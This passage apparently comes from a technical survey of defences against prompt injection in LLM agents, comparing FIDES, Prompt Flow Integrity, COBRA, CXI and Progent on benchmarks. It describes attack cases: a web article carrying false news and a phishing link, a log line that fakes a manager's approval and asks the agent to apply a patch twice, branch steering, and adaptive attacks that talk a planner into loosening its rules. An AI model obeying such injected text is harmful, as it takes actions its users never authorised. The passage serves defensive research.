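According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two policies are enough for most tools. The *trusted action* policy requires that the decision to call the tool and the values of the arguments that matter are both trusted. The *permitted flow* policy requires that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it. In the paper's tests, a tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one of these policies, and other tools with serious effects must satisfy trusted action.

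Suppose the policy for emails requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body. The gateway would then block the last line of the plan above, even if the address were correct, because `address` came from a search of emails that anyone could have sent. If the user had typed the address into the request, the gateway would allow the email, even if its body contained a false appointment.

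FIDES lets the planner choose its steps as it goes and, like the dual model design, hides untrusted results in variables. The planner may open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. Alternatively, a quarantined model can answer a question about the variable. The label then records the answer's format, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text but reject a free-form one.

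The attacker in the example needs only a false "yes" to release the room. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but this holds only for injected instructions. Whether a policy should accept a yes or no depends on what the agent will do with it.

### A planned email that a label stops

Kim and colleagues apply a stricter rule to the content of emails. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to summarise recent news and send the summary to Alice. The agent must search the web, write the summary and send the email, in that order.

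Prompt Flow Integrity is a version of the dual model design. Its trusted part may use all the tools, while its untrusted part has few privileges or none. In one example, a web search returns an article that contains false news and a phishing link. The untrusted part summarises the article, and the software stores the summary as `#DATA1`. The trusted part then calls the email tool with Alice's address and `#DATA1`.

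The email call uses the right tool at the right point in the task, and the recipient is the person the user named, so a gateway that checked only the plan would allow it. Prompt Flow Integrity holds the email back because untrusted data would enter a call that the untrusted part of the agent isn't allowed to make. It shows the user the text and its source, and sends the email only if the user approves.

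The table compares three emails that a plan could include. The FIDES column uses the policy described above, with a trusted decision in each case:

| Recipient | Body | Plan check alone | FIDES | Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the user | From a calendar the user trusts | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Named by the user | From a web search | Sends | Sends | Asks the user |
| Found on a web page | From a web search | Sends | Blocks | Asks the user |

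Neither system can detect whether the news is false. A label records only a value's source, so Prompt Flow Integrity would also withhold an accurate summary.

### What the labels cost

When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. These counts leave out attacks that only change the text an agent produces, for example by making a summary misleading. The researchers had also marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks targeted. Someone setting up a real agent would not know in advance which fields an attacker would use.

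Without an attack, the ordinary agent completed 70% to 99% of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, while FIDES completed 41% to 59%. Many of FIDES's failures were intended. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay whatever a file says, but the planner can no longer make a payment once it has read the file. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, did better with FIDES, which suggests that part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with the variables.

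AgentDojo may still make such defences look more useful than they are. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of prompt injection that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request fully specifies, so a defence can score well by keeping outside information away from the agent. They tested eight defences on tasks where the agent had to decide what to do based on what it read. None combined strong security with high usefulness and low delay.

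Asking the user can recover some blocked tasks. Prompt Flow Integrity interrupted the user about 1.5 times per task on AgentDojo, 64% less often than asking before every tool call. Kim and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against it, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever the system alerted the user. This method favors the system, since users often approve dangerous requests.

Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce how often the agent asks the user for approval. If an email lists ten tasks, their agent can ask once whether to trust the email, instead of asking about each task. On AgentDojo, this design needed, at best, about half as many approvals as FIDES. Their measure assumes no attack is under way and the user always approves. If the user approved an email containing an injection, all the actions that followed would count as trusted.

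### Limiting what each branch may do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that checks the web requests and tool calls that result from an agent's clicks. Labels on the clicks themselves would achieve little, because you can't tell from a click what it will do. COBRA's planner writes a branching plan and sets limits for each branch before the agent sees the screen. The limits can cover which websites the branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. They expire when the agent moves to a different branch.

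An attacker may still be able to choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. In the meeting-room example, the limits could ensure that the agent releases only the three o'clock booking, but if the plan uses the calendar to check whether the meeting is cancelled, a false cancellation there could still trigger the release.

The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks to test branch steering and related attacks. The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent whose only defense was fixing its plan in advance, barely below the 94.4% against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the agent with only a fixed plan. An attack counted as a success only if it broke one of the limits in force, so this result shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but not that the limits always match what the user wants.

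COBRA can set detailed limits on what an agent does on a website only if it has a description of the site's operations. In another benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without such descriptions because they used a different operation on a site the agent had permission to visit. With the descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19.

The researchers also tested COBRA on 361 ordinary computer tasks without any attacks. With up to five attempts at each task, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% in an ordinary agent loop and 38.8% in COBRA, largely because in COBRA the model has to plan without seeing the screen.

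### Separate authorisation for each part of an action

Labels on arguments don't settle what an action will do or whether the agent should take it. A coding agent may use untrusted text to write a patch, and the patch's text alone doesn't determine what the patch will do when the agent applies it. An injection may also cause the agent to repeat a call whose arguments are all legitimate. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses both problems by requiring separate authorisation for an action's fields, its effect and the decision to carry it out.

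Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a log that names the faulty file, but an attacker has added a line saying that a manager has approved the change and that the agent should apply it twice. Under Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, the log can contribute to some parts of the action and not to others:

| Part of the action | What the agent may take from the log | What authorises it |
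|---|---|---|
| Tool and operation | Nothing | The policy for the task |
| File path | A path that passes a check | A release that is valid only for the path field |
| Patch | Information that helps the model write it | Approval of the exact change to this version of the code |
| Approval status | Nothing | A trusted approval record |
| Decision to act, or to act again | Nothing | A permission that the software can use only once |
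| Text of a comment | Any text, as a quotation | The comment field accepts text that authorises nothing |

An authorisation can be limited to a single field. For example, ordinary code checks that the path leads to a file in the project and then allows it only in the path field, so the same string can't become the name of a program to run. If another agent later reads the quoted comment, the text counts as untrusted again.

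For the patch, software works out which files will change and what they will contain before and after. The authorisation covers only that exact change, so an attacker can't reuse it once the code has changed. Other kinds of action need their own methods. A database command, for instance, has to be interpreted under the permissions of the account that will run it.

The software records all these details in an *action manifest* and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the manifest does. The authorisations refer to that one manifest. Writing *m* for the manifest, the rule is

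Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

An action may therefore run only if its fields, its effect and the decision to carry it out are all authorised for the same *m*. Nobody can combine permission to edit one file with permission to run a different patch. The manifest also prevents changes between the check and the action, as the protected register does in a program.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether all three parts were needed by running 20 small attack cases against reduced versions of the system. A version that tracked the sources of arguments stopped 12. Another, which limited permissions to particular fields but didn't record which permissions the agent had used, stopped 10. The full system stopped all 20, and all six legitimate cases still worked. The reduced versions only approximate other researchers' designs, so the results can't be used to rank CXI against FIDES or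 CaMeL.

### What the CXI tests found

The larger tests measured *escapes*, in which an action ran without one of the required authorisations:

| Test | Episodes | Safe task completions | Observed escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 720 | 199 | 0 |
| Code repositories | 400 | 231 | 0 |

The 720 episodes in the AgentDojo row cover six configurations, and only some of them used the full set of checks. The zero applies to the 204 actions that those checks allowed to run. The 199 completions come from all six configurations, so they don't give a completion rate for CXI.

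In the code test, all 400 episodes used the full checks. The 231 safe completions amount to 58%, and the other 169 episodes failed at three different stages:

- In 73, the software could not parse the model's output. The agent did nothing harmful, but it did nothing useful either.
- In 61, the output was well formed, but the proposed change did not receive authorisation. Some of these changes may have deserved rejection and others may have been good fixes. The published totals don't separate them.
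- In 35, the agent made an authorised change that did not complete the task.

CXI is therefore far from letting a coding agent work as usual while blocking only attacks. It is unclear how much less useful it makes the agent, because there is no completion rate for the same models without the checks. Better models or a simpler output format might reduce the 73 parsing failures. The 61 refusals depend on how well people write the rules for acceptable changes, and another 35 changes were permitted but unsuccessful.

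The absence of escapes also doesn't rule out harm. If a rule wrongly approves a dangerous patch, the patch is authorised, so running it doesn't count as an escape. The result mainly confirms that the gateway enforces the rules it has. In separate tests, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 adversarial cases in one set and 85 of 400 in another, so the gateway had many proposals to reject.

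Writing the rules is a large part of the work. The policies that Santos-Grueiro audited cover 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of which need protection. The audit initially found 18 problems, such as fields that accepted too much free text and payloads wrongly classified as harmless data.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo mostly use attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that such tests have misled researchers before. Researchers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of twelve earlier defences, which relied on filters or on the model's own resistance. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

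Defences that check actions with ordinary code have had much less testing of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on one of them, Progent, in which a model writes rules for permitted tool calls and plain code enforces them. The model can also loosen the rules after reading tool results, so the researchers designed an attack to persuade it that a harmful action was a routine part of the task. They used three of AgentDojo's four settings and a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B:

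| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The defence held, but the agent completed considerably fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack may also have been weak. The researchers suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it, and in one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle, though they describe their result as one small data point.

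The test did not include an attack that uses only the tools and actions the agent already has permission to use. A fixed plan still allows this kind of attack, and data-oriented attacks on programs suggest that it deserves the most attention. The test also did not cover FIDES, Prompt Flow Integrity or CXI.

### How much of the 2005 theorem carries over?

The central argument of the theorem works for an agent that fixes its whole plan first. Let *P* be the plan, *i* the position that the software has reached in it, and *D* all the data that tools have returned. An attack can then change the agent's state only like this:

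(*P*, *i* | *D*) → (*P*, *i* | *D*′)

As in the attack step of the 2005 model, the attacker can change the data but not the plan or the software's position in it. The software starts at the first line of *P* and always takes its next call from *P*, so by induction the plan allows every call it makes. False data may decide which branch of an `if` statement runs, but both branches are in the plan.

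This proof is simpler than the 2005 proof for programs, where the difficult case was the indirect jump. The tool names in the plan for John's email are constants, so it contains only the equivalents of direct calls and ordinary branches. When a model chooses each tool during the run, as in PlanGuard or AuthGraph, indirect transfers return and the guarantee depends on an exact check of every choice.

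Most of the theorem's conditions have counterparts for agents:

| For a program | For an agent |
|---|---|
| An attacker can't change the code | Untrusted text can't influence the plan, either while the model writes it or afterwards |
| The processor doesn't execute data | Tool results never become new steps in the plan |
| An ID appears only at permitted destinations | A tool's name leads only to the tool that the user approved |
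| The program jumps to the address it checked | The gateway carries out exactly the call it checked |
| Each instruction has a defined effect | Each tool does what its description says and nothing else |
| A verifier confirms that the code meets the theorem's conditions | Software can check the plan's form, but not whether it matches what the user meant |

The last row shows the largest difference. A program's code defines what it can do, so an analysis of the code can include every legitimate path, though it also includes some extra ones. An agent has no such code for a new request. A model has to infer the legitimate paths from a sentence such as "Pay the bill in the email", and two careful people might write different plans for it. If the model misreads the request, the gateway will still enforce the resulting plan.

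Nobody can build a verifier like the 2005 one for an agent's plan, since the user's intention is written down only in the ambiguous request. Zingrillo and colleagues partly work around the planner's mistakes by having it write five plans and merging them into one. This helped the agent finish tasks on the first attempt, but it gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

An agent's plan has an advantage over a program's control-flow graph because it covers a single request, while the graph has to include everything the program might do for any user. If the user asks only for a summary of the calendar, the plan needs no tool for sending email or deleting files. The web server nginx benefits from a similar separation between its processes.

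The guarantee depends on assumptions about three parts of the system.

**The planner** must read only trusted text, and it must understand the request. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the models are trustworthy, which fails if the user pastes in text from an attacker. Even when the assumption holds, the planner can make a poor decision. In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. All the labels were correct and the agent broke no policy, but it judged the transactions by their amounts, without reading what they were for, and changed the password.

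The tools must behave as described. COBRA stores a digest of each approved tool description and refuses to continue if the description changes, but this check can't detect what a tool does on a server that an attacker controls. In 13 of 1,223 cases in one benchmark, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and only the server's hidden behaviour differed, so no check on the call could have told them apart.

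The gateway must be able to inspect every action with an outside effect, in enough detail to judge it. COBRA checks web requests and calls to approved tools, but a desktop program can send email or change files without using either. Some requests also omit details the gateway needs. For example, an online shop may receive only the item numbers in a basket, so the gateway can't compare the total with the user's spending limit. If the gateway uses labels, someone also has to assign them correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.
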